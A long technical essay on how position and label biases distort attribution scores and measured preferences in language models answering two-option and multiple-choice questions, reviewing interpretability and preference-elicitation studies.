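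With $P = 0.4$, the content component still gets the higher score, but the position component gets a negative score instead of zero. With $P = 1.0$, the value in the running example, the position component appears to drive the preference and the content component appears to oppose it. In both cases the two averages sum to 1, so checking that the scores add up to the whole change would not reveal the error.

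The distortion has two causes. First, content and position oppose each other in one of the orders, so the change in logit is small, and dividing by it gives that order too much weight. Second, if the position effect is larger than the content preference, the change in that order reverses sign, and the division then reverses the sign of every component's score. This reversal happens on exactly those questions where, with the effect of the letters averaged out, the model would choose a different plan in each order.

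The content score depends only on the ratio of $P$ to $d$. It is 1.01 when the ratio is 0.1, 5.26 when it is 0.9, and −4.76 when it is 1.1. A few questions with ratios near 1 can therefore outweigh many others in the average. Dropping cases in which the logit hardly moves removes the worst of these questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take such a case to mean that the model doesn't distinguish the clean prompt from the corrupted one or has nearly the same preference for both plans. Under the separable model, it can also mean that a strong content preference and an equally strong position effect have cancelled. If the researcher then drops only that order of the question, the scores from the remaining order keep their full position effect.

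Averaging before dividing avoids these problems. The researcher adds the raw scores from the two orders and divides by the sum of the two changes in logit:

$$\frac{s_i^{A} + s_i^{B*}}{\Delta z_A + \Delta z_B^{*}}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the clean logit minus the corrupted one. Under the separable model the denominator is $2d$, so the content component scores 1 and the position component 0. The ratio is unstable only when the content preference itself is close to zero, and in that case there is little preference to explain.

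Without the division, however, a component's scores could cancel across questions. A component that carries the content preference would score 0.8 on a question where the model prefers the short-term plan by that amount and −0.8 on one where it prefers the long-term plan equally strongly, for an average of zero. Dividing within each question makes both scores 1, but the normalised scores then measure only how much of the model's preference a component accounts for, not which plan it favours. A head that promotes the long-term plan gets a positive short-term score whenever the model prefers the long-term plan.

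The published result may still be correct. The researchers report that the model's preference was stable under order swaps when it chose between two investments with no deadline. If this also holds for the attribution questions, the position effect is smaller than the content preference on most of them and the signs don't reverse, although some inflation remains. Within one order, the division also leaves the relative scores for a question unchanged, because every component's score is divided by the same number. Computing the layer profile separately for each order, or dividing after averaging, would show whether the peaks depend on this step.

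### Components that an average hides

Even a correct average discards information. Four components might have these raw scores in the two orders:

| Component | Short-term plan first | Long-term plan first | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging makes Y look as unimportant as Z, although Y has the largest effect on the answer in each order. It also makes W and X look equally important, although X works against the short-term plan when the long-term plan comes first. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the scores for both orders, or the average and half the difference between the two scores.

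A zero average doesn't show that a component ignores content. Suppose that a head raises the letter of the first-listed plan only when the two plans have different time horizons. On questions where the horizons differ, it would score 5 in one order and −5 in the other, like any head that favors first place. These scores would average to zero even though the head responds to time. Looking at the score for each order would reveal the head but not what it responds to. To learn that, the researcher would also need questions in which both plans have the same time horizon. On those questions, the time-sensitive head would stop raising the first plan's letter, while an ordinary position head would continue to do so.

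Averaging each order's scores over all questions can hide the same pattern again. A head might score 2 and 0 in the two orders on half the questions, and 0 and 2 on the other half. Its average is then 1 in both orders, which looks like a stable content effect. Vardasbi and colleagues found judges whose favoured position changed from pair to pair, so this could happen in practice. Averaging the absolute half-difference between the orders would give 1 for this head and 0 for a stable one. Random error also makes scores differ between the orders, so the researcher would have to compare this average with the value expected by chance.

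### Giving position its own score

Two methods for scoring input features measure the effect of order directly instead of averaging it out. Both build on the Shapley value from game theory. To compute it, a researcher adds a feature to a set of other features, records how much the output changes, and averages the change over all possible sets, with weights that depend on set size. The calculation normally leaves every feature in its place, so the score combines the effect of a feature's content with the effect of its position.

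*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) treats a sequence of $n$ words as $2n$ features. Half record which words occur, and the other half record whether each word is in its place. Removing an order feature means letting that word's place vary at random. The $2n$ attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the sentence and its output on an empty baseline.

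They tested this on three small networks that read strings of eight symbols. The first detects whether the first two symbols match, the second whether any two neighbouring symbols match, and the third whether any symbol occurs twice. When the first two symbols match, all three networks answer yes, and ordinary Shapley values credit only those two symbols in each case. With order features, the positions of those two symbols receive credit in the first two networks but not in the third.

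The remaining two networks can be distinguished by comparing two versions of the method, one that keeps words in their absolute positions and one that keeps only their relative order. The two versions give similar scores for the network that needs neighbouring repeats. For the network that needs the repeat at the start, the relative version spreads the credit over all eight positions, because shifting any symbol can move the repeated pair away from the start.

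Separate order scores also showed why a retrained model had improved. In the test, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, with pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors". In the original model, a version of BERT, the shared words pushed towards "yes" with a total score of 1.01, and the order features pushed towards "no" with 0.60. Extra training on inverted sentences raised accuracy from 58% to 67%. The words' score fell to 0.36, but the order score barely changed, at 0.58. The training had made "yes" less likely without increasing the use of order. When the two sentences were identical, the retrained model's accuracy was 64%, while the original model answered every case correctly.

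Lu and Datta also applied integrated gradients to the vectors that encode position in a transformer. Over all word and order features, the scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the known right answer, compared with 0.96 for their own method with absolute positions. One likely reason is that a straight line between two sets of position vectors passes through values that don't match any real order. The temporal-preference pipeline avoids this by applying integrated gradients only between prompts that present the texts in the same order, and changing the order in a separate run.

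*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) calculates a Shapley score for every feature in every position, with the other features shuffled around it. The average of a feature's scores over all positions is its value importance. The slope of a straight line fitted to those scores is its position importance, which is positive if the feature contributes more when it comes later. With two positions, these numbers contain the same information as the average and half the difference in the previous table. With more positions, a straight line can miss some patterns, such as an option gaining equally from coming first or last.

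The toy example for OrdShap is a sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that order. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves have value only as a pair. The sequence is worth nothing because the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't make a pair, so ordinary Shapley values give every item zero. OrdShap gives the hats and the bag positive value importance because they would have been worth something in another order. On hospital records, OrdShap attributed a bedside glucose test's effect on the predicted length of stay mainly to the test's place in the sequence, whereas the ordinary method gave the test a high score without separating out the effect of position.

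The full calculation covers every subset of features in every order. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and more than 3.6 million orders, so Hill and colleagues estimate the scores from samples. A question with two options, each treated as one feature, has only four subsets and two orders.

On such a question, the two methods would measure different effects of position. Suppose the output is the log-odds of the short-term plan's letter, the separable model holds, and removing an option means replacing its text with something neutral. In presentation 1 of the running example, the log-odds are 2.3. Lu and Datta's method would assign 0.8 to the texts and 1.5 to the order features, because shuffling the options averages out the combined bias. OrdShap would not assign the 1.5 to either option, because neutral text in first place gets the same advantage.

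OrdShap's position importance would therefore measure only interactions between content and position. The head that always raises the letter of whichever option comes first would add nothing to either option's scores. The head that raises the short-term plan's letter only when that plan comes first would give the plan a contribution of 1 in first place and 0 in second, so the plan would have a value importance of 0.5 and a position importance of −1. Extra runs with neutral text let OrdShap separate that interaction from a content preference, which swap averaging can't do. However, a choice that involves neutral text may be an unusual task for the model.

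Both methods also need scores matched by content. If the researcher used the log-odds of "A" over "B" as the output, a plan that the model tends to choose would raise the log-odds when it comes first and lower them when it comes second. OrdShap would then count a preference based only on content as position importance.

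## How models tie a label to an option

Swap averaging is easiest to justify if a model first chooses between the options by content and then looks up the letter of its choice. Swapping the letters would then change the letter it looks up but not its choice. But if the letters or the order also affect how the model reads the options, the two presentations can produce different preferences, and the average mixes them. Researchers have looked inside models for symbol binding, the step that links an option to its letter, mostly using test questions with a correct answer.

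### How a model finds the letter

An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. It then attends to the tokens whose keys match best, meaning it copies information from them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers MMLU questions. They measured how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the correct letter's logit. The 45 largest contributors accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

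Some attention heads, called "correct letter heads", attend to the label of the correct option at the last token of the prompt and raise that letter's logit. They depend on other heads, the "content gatherers", which attend to the text of the correct option and pass on information that the correct letter heads use in their queries. This is close to the order that swap averaging needs, in which the text settles the choice and the label comes afterwards. A smaller Chinchilla model, with 7 billion parameters, had some of the knowledge but could not look up the matching letter. It scored 32% on MMLU when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts, and 26%, close to guessing, when they compared the letters.

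The lookup in the large model depended partly on which letters the list used. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance on lists lettered A to D. When they replaced the letters with random capitals, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They concluded that the heads match partly on an item's place in the list and partly on its letter. Most of the MLPs among the 45 contributors were also specialised. They strongly raised one or two letters when those were correct, but helped little or even did harm when another letter was correct. The effect of such an MLP depends on content and label together, so its attribution score for the same option changes with the option's letter.

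Label bias can come from simpler components. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) traced GPT-2 models' preference for "A" mainly to a few MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In each of five test sets, GPT-2 Large chose "A" on at least 97.6% of the questions, although "A" was never the correct answer. One vector in the model's layer 34 mainly raises the logits of tokens such as "A" and "An". The bias persisted when the questions consisted of random characters or words, as expected from the constant label term in the separable model.

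Li and Gao then edited these vectors, subtracting the output direction for "A" and adding eight times the direction for another letter. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in many cases, but this is weak evidence that GPT-2 assesses content well, because the edit favours the other letters and "A" was never correct. The smallest GPT-2 model hardly manages the format, scoring 6% on simple colour questions in a later study. GPT-2 may therefore have a label bias but no binding, whereas a stronger model would have both.

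In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) chose three open models that can handle the multiple-choice format. They ran each model on two versions of a question with the correct answer in different positions, and copied the activations at the last token from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the activations from layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, and most of this effect came through a single attention head. Later layers then increased the chosen letter's score.

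When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave probability to A, B, C and D as an intermediate step, even though those letters were not among the labels. Several layers later, they switched abruptly to the right letter. Olmo switched at layer 29, which was also decisive when the two prompts differed only in whether the labels were letters or numerals. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position.

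A default letter for each position could produce the interaction between position and label that distorted the usual swap in the earlier example. In presentation 3, the first option is labeled B. If the model prefers that option but initially represents it as "A", it has to correct the letter, and an incomplete correction leaves some extra score on "A", the other plan's label. The measured preference would then shrink whenever the letters are out of order, as it did from 1.0 to 0.6. Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't test lists with A and B exchanged, so this is only a possible mechanism.

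Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, directly tested the idea that the model stores the position of the correct answer and uses it to retrieve the label. They call this stored position an ordering ID, a number from 1 to 4. Suppose the options in one prompt are labelled A to D and the first is correct, while the options in another have different letters and the third is correct. The researchers copy a few selected features of the second run's activations into the first. If those features encode a position, the model should output "C", the third label in the first prompt. If they encode a label, it should output the correct letter from the second prompt.

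Both predictions held, each for a different set of features. With the best method and layer, models gave the output predicted for a position in 91% to 100% of cases on colour questions, and in 84% and 88% on school science questions. They gave the output predicted for a label in 94% to 100% of cases. The researchers got these figures by training a search to find features with the predicted effect, and they dropped questions that the model got wrong. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a follow-up competition, reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods, although a more flexible search can also find a match more easily. The test takes the winning position as given, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

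### Reading the winner before the letter

Wong and colleagues examined the earlier part of the process in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 school science questions with four options each, and tested the probes on the rest and on 100 colour questions.

Their first probe reads the activations at the line break after each option and predicts whether that option is correct. Its accuracy on the science questions rose with depth. It also transferred perfectly to the colour questions from layer 12 onwards in the Llama model and from layer 20 onwards in the Qwen model. The activations therefore carry some signal of an option's correctness before the model reaches the position where it answers.

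A second probe predicts which of the four options is the winner. The researchers trained it separately at the line breaks after the last option and at the tokens of the answer prompt (the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket). At the line breaks, the probe could identify the winner from the middle layers, but at the answer prompt it could do so only from later layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

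In the usual layout, the third option is always C, so a probe for the winner could be reading either its position or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the texts in place and ran the same probes without retraining them. They scored each prediction twice, once against the winner's position and once against its new letter:

| Where the probe reads | Scored against the winner's position | Scored against the winner's new letter |
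|---|---|---|
| End of the options | strong in the middle layers | fails in every layer |
| Answer prompt | fails close to the output | rises late, to nearly perfect |

The probes at the end of the options had learned the winner's position, and the late probes at the answer prompt had learned its letter. From this, Wong and colleagues infer that the model first selects a winner, once it has read the options, and then binds it to a letter shortly before answering. They describe the first stage as a choice in "content space", but the probe reads the winner's position in the list, which is much like the ordering ID that Mueller and colleagues found. The model may therefore need to translate content to position and then position to label. A position bias could enter at the first translation and a label bias at the second.

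### Patching the choice and the letter

Wong and colleagues also ran patching experiments to test whether the models use the information the probes read. They made two kinds of corrupted prompt. One swaps the letters of the correct option and another option, as between presentations 1 and 3. The other swaps their texts and leaves the letters in place, as between presentations 1 and 2. Both swaps change which letter is correct. They scored the patches by recovery, measured here on the clean letter's logit.

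Wong and colleagues first patched only the part of the activations that the winner probe reads. At the end of the options, the effect was negligible, even though the probe could read the winner there. At the opening bracket, the last token before the answer, the effect rose sharply to above 1, meaning the patched model favoured the clean letter more than it had in the clean run. They conclude that the early signal does not control the answer by itself and that the model converts it into another form near the output. Alternatively, the model may go back to the individual options when it answers, and the readable winner at the end of the list may be a by-product.

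A second experiment supports the idea that the individual options matter. The researchers patched the activations at the line breaks after two options, the correct one and the one it had been exchanged with. They transferred either the whole activation or only the part along the correctness probe's direction. They also had to decide which option in the corrupted prompt should receive each clean activation, the one with the same text or the one with the same letter:

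| Exchanged in the corrupted prompt | Options matched by | Llama, correctness only | Llama, whole activation | Qwen, correctness only | Qwen, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| letters | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| texts | text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| texts | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Patching correctness alone works when the options are matched by letter, but has little or even a negative effect when they are matched by text. Wong and colleagues take this to mean that the correctness signal is coupled to the label. A simpler reading is that the model outputs the letter of whichever option is marked as correct, as a pointer should. Suppose the correct answer is white, which is A in the clean prompt and B in the corrupted one, where grey is now A. Matching by text copies white's correctness onto white,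 which should change very little because white is correct in both prompts. Matching by letter copies it onto grey instead, and the answer moves towards "A", grey's letter.

When only the letters change, the whole activations after "white" can differ only because of the letters, since the text and its position are the same. Copying in the clean activations restored the clean letter completely in the Llama model and by three quarters in the Qwen model. This suggests that both models store an option's letter with the option as they process the list. If so, the late binding step retrieves an existing link rather than creating one.

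### The same judgement in two formats

Work on models used as judges gives indirect evidence of a separate output step. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to judge the same material in two ways, with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a category such as "Yes" or "No". The two answers could conflict. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

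The researchers used attribution patching to find the connections between components that mattered most for each format, ratings and categories. They call the connections that both formats share the "Latent Evaluator" and the rest "Task Formatters". When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both formats, 9 only to ratings and 5 only to categories. Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' judgement. In four of the five models, all but Gemma-3-12B, this usually damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random components, which suggests that the shared part is specific to judging.

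Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the shared part carries the verdict by copying its activations from a prompt that had received a rating of 5 into a classification prompt with a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive for at least 99% of the pairs on four of the five tasks. The share was at most 25% in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Gemma-3-27B it ranged from 0% on grammar to 96.8% on sentence similarity. They attribute the failures mainly to the formatters, which may not work with a signal from another format, but acknowledge that the shared signal itself could differ between formats in those cases.

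These experiments change the requested output but not the material being judged. Swapping two letters is similar, although the letters come earlier in the prompt. Reordering the options changes what the model has read when it evaluates each one, so evidence that formats share an evaluator doesn't show that the evaluation is the same in both orders.

### Why the first option is different

Wong and colleagues found signs that order and labels both affect how a model represents the options. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the activations at the option letters. In both models, the first option stood apart from the others, and the activations at each later letter split into two groups, depending on whether the option just before it was correct. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the pattern in Qwen3-8B changed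 substantially, while the pattern in the Llama model depended more on the order of the list. Relabelling the options therefore affects how Qwen3-8B represents them, not only the final step of looking up the letter. However, principal component analysis shows only what varies, and the model may not use these differences to answer. The split by correctness was also less clear on the science questions, and on the colour questions it could reflect whether the preceding option repeated a word from the question.

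The special status of the first option follows partly from how these models read. Since each token can draw only on earlier ones, the activations at the end of each option are as follows, where $Q$ is the question and $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the options in the order shown:

$$h_1 = f(Q, o_1), \qquad h_2 = f(Q, o_1, o_2)$$

The model encodes the second option with the first in context, but $h_1$, its encoding of the first, is fixed before it reads the second. It can still use $h_1$ to compare the two at tokens in or after the second option. Reversing the list changes which option is encoded without the other in context, so the two orders produce four different encodings, two for each option.

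*Lost in the Prompt Order* uses the same argument to explain why models do worse when a passage of evidence comes after the answer options rather than before: the options' encodings are then "context-blind". Models that read in both directions show almost no gap. According to the paper, repeating the options after the passage also helps, because the second copy can draw on the evidence. By the same reasoning, repeating a list of two plans would let the model read each plan after having seen the other. This is an inference, because the paper studies passages and not competing options.

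Each label comes before its option's text, so at the label's token the model has read only the earlier options. Lieberum and colleagues describe how an attention head could use this to find the correct option and its letter in one step. The head ignores any label that comes after the correct option. Among the remaining labels, it attends most to the one with the most incorrect options before it, which is always the label of the correct option. They think one head in Chinchilla may use a variant of this rule.

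With only two options, the rule amounts to accepting or rejecting the first one. A model that does this can produce the same log-odds as one that compares the options, so we can infer little about the process from the log-odds. Suppose a model assesses only the first plan and outputs the second label if it rejects that plan. Its log-odds of accepting are 2.3 for the short-term plan and 0.7 for the long-term plan. The log-odds of the short-term plan are then 2.3 in presentation 1 and −0.7 in presentation 2, as in the running example. Swap averaging again gives a content preference of 0.8 and a bias of 1.5, although this model has no constant preference for either place.

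In this model, the 0.8 is half the difference between two separate assessments, and the 1.5 is their average. The model would prefer the first position when both plans are attractive and the second when both are unattractive. The apparent position bias would therefore change from question to question, as it did for the judges Vardasbi and colleagues studied. The average would still identify the plan the model finds more acceptable, but half the gap between the two orders would no longer measure a bias separate from content.

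To distinguish this model from one that compares the plans, a researcher can keep the first plan fixed and replace the second. If the model only accepts or rejects the first plan, its log-odds stay the same whatever comes second. A real model could also behave in a way between these two, for instance by discounting a later option only when the earlier one is acceptable. If this affects the two plans unequally, some of the effect remains in the average.

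### From test questions to preferences

The best-supported finding is that several models represent the chosen option's position separately from its letter and determine the letter late in their computation. Different methods support this in models from several families, but most of the direct evidence concerns models with at most 8 billion parameters that answer colour or school science questions without reasoning first. The studies also concentrate on cases where the process works. Mueller and colleagues excluded wrong answers, and Wiegreffe and colleagues selected models that did well. These selections leave out or underrepresent close choices, where order matters most. Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias.

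Choosing between two plans may also need a different process from answering a factual question. A model can decide whether "white" is correct without considering the other colours, so it can mark each option as it reads. The question about innovation has no correct answer, so the model may form a preference only by comparing the plans, and the order of reading matters most in that comparison.

The attributions that Rios-Sialer and colleagues computed for such choices peaked in the later layers, which is compatible with a late binding step. But a first stage that ignores the labels would get no score with their label-swapped prompts, so the experiment can't show whether one exists. Wong and colleagues' permutation test would be more informative if researchers trained the probes to predict which plan the model itself chooses. If, at the end of the options, the probes could read the chosen plan's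 position, and shuffling the letters didn't change that reading, the two-stage account would extend to preferences. This result wouldn't show whether the model makes the same choice in both orders.

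## What it means when the two orders disagree

When a model picks one plan in one order and the other plan after a swap, swap averaging puts its preference near 50%. That number has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no preference, it may follow a rule such as "choose the first", or it may form a different preference in each order. The table shows how often three imaginary models choose the short-term plan on two questions:

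| Model | Question 1, plan first | Question 1, plan second | Question 2, plan first | Question 2, plan second | Average, each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses the first | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Preference depends on order | 90% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The scores for each order are enough to identify the indifferent model. Question 1 alone can't distinguish the other two, because a model that usually follows the rule could also produce 90% and 10%. The difference shows on question 2, where the third model favours the plan listed second, as some of Vardasbi and colleagues' judges did on some pairs.

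An average of 50% can also hide an ordinary preference that a much larger bias has swamped, unless the researcher averages log-odds.

### The case for indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that a model which gives the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they pooled the answers from both orders. They then gave each outcome $x$ a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

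$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held out of the fit, the model's preferences are coherent.

Order effects were rarer in larger models but didn't disappear. On a handful of pairs where the models showed no clear preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". To find out what such answers mean, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging markedly improved predictions of held-out choices for a wide range of models. A model that always answers "A" appears to choose an outcome 100% of the time in one order and never in the other. Averaging turns this into 50%, which the formula can represent by giving both outcomes the same mean utility.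 Because the 50% fitted the model's other choices, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "always pick A" is a learned way to convey indifference when the prompt allows no other.

The paper's example is a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice depended on the letter. A person might also be undecided at an amount between those two.

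This is good evidence that an order effect on some pairs doesn't make a model's other choices meaningless. It is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent on the affected pairs, because a small preference and a constant label bias produce the same answers. Suppose that the letter A always adds 2 to an option's log-odds, and that the model prefers the money by the amounts in the second column:

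| Amount | Content preference for the money | Log-odds, money is A | Log-odds, money is B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −3 | −1 | −5 | car both times |
| $3,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | "A" both times |
| $10,000 | 4 | 6 | 2 | money both times |

Averaging would improve the fit of a utility model here too, because it cancels the bias of 2, even though this language model doesn't use "A" to express indifference and slightly prefers $3,000 to the car. A researcher with access to the logits could tell the two explanations apart by raising the amount in small steps. If the bias is constant, the average log-odds of choosing the money would rise steadily through the range where the model answers "A" twice. If the model values every amount in that range the same as the car, the average would stay near zero.

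Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report results that fit a position bias present on every question. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The models ranked the portfolios consistently and almost always chose one with a higher return and lower risk, but changing a portfolio's position could change the strength of the preference. Buchanan and Foster conclude that this instability shows up in a model's choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. That would explain why order matters more when a model is uncertain, without assuming that the model responds to uncertainty in a special way.

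A good fit is also weak evidence that a preference affects anything beyond the forced choice. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then asked the same models for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could produce better work. The models may still prefer some outcomes, but the prospect of a higher-ranked outcome did not act as an incentive.

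### A deadline that only one option can meet

The indifference explanation is most plausible when neither answer is wrong. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested a case where one answer is wrong. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model from their attribution experiments, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The 960 prompts combined ten time-horizon settings (one with no horizon), three long-term rewards, eight framings of the scenario, two label styles and both orders. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the six-month option pays out in time.

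| Time horizon | Long-term option chosen | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% |
| 6 months | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

Each row covers 48 pairs of prompts that differ only in order. Judging by the percentages, at one year the model changed its choice on 45 pairs and consistently chose the short-term option on the other 3. At two years it changed its choice on all 48. At five years it again changed its choice on 45, but on the other 3 it consistently chose the long-term option, which could not pay out in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that at these horizons the model essentially picks whatever comes first, and they conclude that it is "positionally polarized" rather than uncertain.

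The deadline gives the model a reason to choose the short-term option, so treating the 50% as indifference would miss the failure. The rewards also suggest that the options were not nearly tied. In Mazeika and colleagues' example, raising the money from $3,000 to $10,000 ended the order effect, but here, raising the long-term reward from $100,000 to $500,000 hardly changed it. If the two options had been almost equal in value, the fivefold increase should have made the model favor the long-term option. The deadline did not determine the choice, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether the model ignored it or gave it some weight that the position effect outweighed.

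The model chose the six-month option every time for a horizon of six months and the ten-year option every time for horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. Position decided nearly every choice only when the horizon lay between the two payout dates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model follows a lookup pattern instead of responding gradually to the length of the horizon.

A model can make the same choice in both orders and still use the time horizon incorrectly. Qwen3-4B, from the same family as the model above, made the same choice in both orders on 83% of pairs with a five-year horizon, yet it chose the long-term option 92% of the time. By comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose that option at most 3% of the time for horizons of one to five years.

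Without a deadline, the same kind of flip is harder to call a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the long-term option on every prompt that listed it second and on 23% of those that listed it first. Neither order produced the moderate preference for waiting that its 62% average suggests. It is still a reasonable explanation that the model is indifferent between the options and picks the second by default.

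Pooling flips with consistent choices can also distort comparisons. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether models favour text written by a model, especially their own. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where both orders gave the same choice. Position decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and only 26% of those with other models' descriptions. Over all trials, the model therefore seemed to favour its own texts less than other models' texts, by 19.5 percentage points. Among the items decided by content, it favoured its own texts more, by 1.9 points. However, dropping the flips also removes the pairs on which the model's preference is likely to be weakest.

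### Giving models a neutral answer

If forced choices hide indifference, models should choose a neutral answer when they can. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked which of two abstract values mattered more, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The pairs were drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of the neutral answers on 48.2% to 100% of comparisons.

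The researchers then checked whether the remaining answers predicted what the models would choose in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They ranked the 16 values once from the abstract comparisons and once from the dilemmas, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. With forced choices throughout, the correlation for LLaMA-3.1-405B was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and leaving them out of the ranking raised it to about 0.7. The correlation rose markedly for the models in general, which suggests that many forced answers had added noise to the ranking.

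When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. Some models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a stable ranking, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the values and the choices conflict.

These results support part of the indifference explanation, since a model's forced choice often doesn't reflect a preference it would state if it could answer neutrally. But Mahajan and colleagues varied the available answers, not the order of the options, so the study doesn't show that models give neutral answers on the pairs where their choice changes with the order. Of the two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" states indifference, while "Depends" may mean that the model would have a clear preference if given a missing detail. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly chose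 "Depends".

### More than one ordering

A model could also hold several definite preferences and apply different ones on different runs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for this in seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair among 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the longer-lived isotope, or whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. The researchers used four wordings, both orders and random labels, and took repeated samples.

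The researchers first tested whether a single scale of scores with random noise could explain the choices. On such a scale, if a model prefers $x$ to $y$ 80% of the time and $y$ to $z$ 70% of the time, it must prefer $x$ to $z$ at least 80% of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models violated this condition more than random noise would produce. The violations persisted when the researchers analysed each wording and each order separately, so a change of order can't be their only source.

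The condition assumes that the noise has the same variance for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the condition even when the outcomes have a single ordering. It can't produce cycles, but Chawla and colleagues found some. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

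Their alternative is a mixture of orderings. Ordering $k$ applies on a share $\pi_k$ of the occasions and gives each item $i$ a score $\theta_{ik}$. With probability $\alpha_k$ the model chooses at random, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

A 50% result can come from either part of this expression. If $\alpha_k$ is 1 throughout, the model picks at random. If $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the model picks $i$ with probability 0.95 in one ordering and 0.05 in another, equally common one, the average is again 50%, even though the model has a strong preference in each ordering. The pattern over many pairs can distinguish these cases, but a single pair can't.

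The mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, and it helped most on the car dilemmas and the isotopes. The effective number of orderings in the car dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These orderings don't necessarily represent values. The effective number was 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, which have a correct ranking, and Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to persistent errors about particular items. The highest counts are also the least certain, because the researchers allowed at most five orderings and their method became less reliable on artificial data when the true number was five. They also note that correlated noise could look like several orderings.

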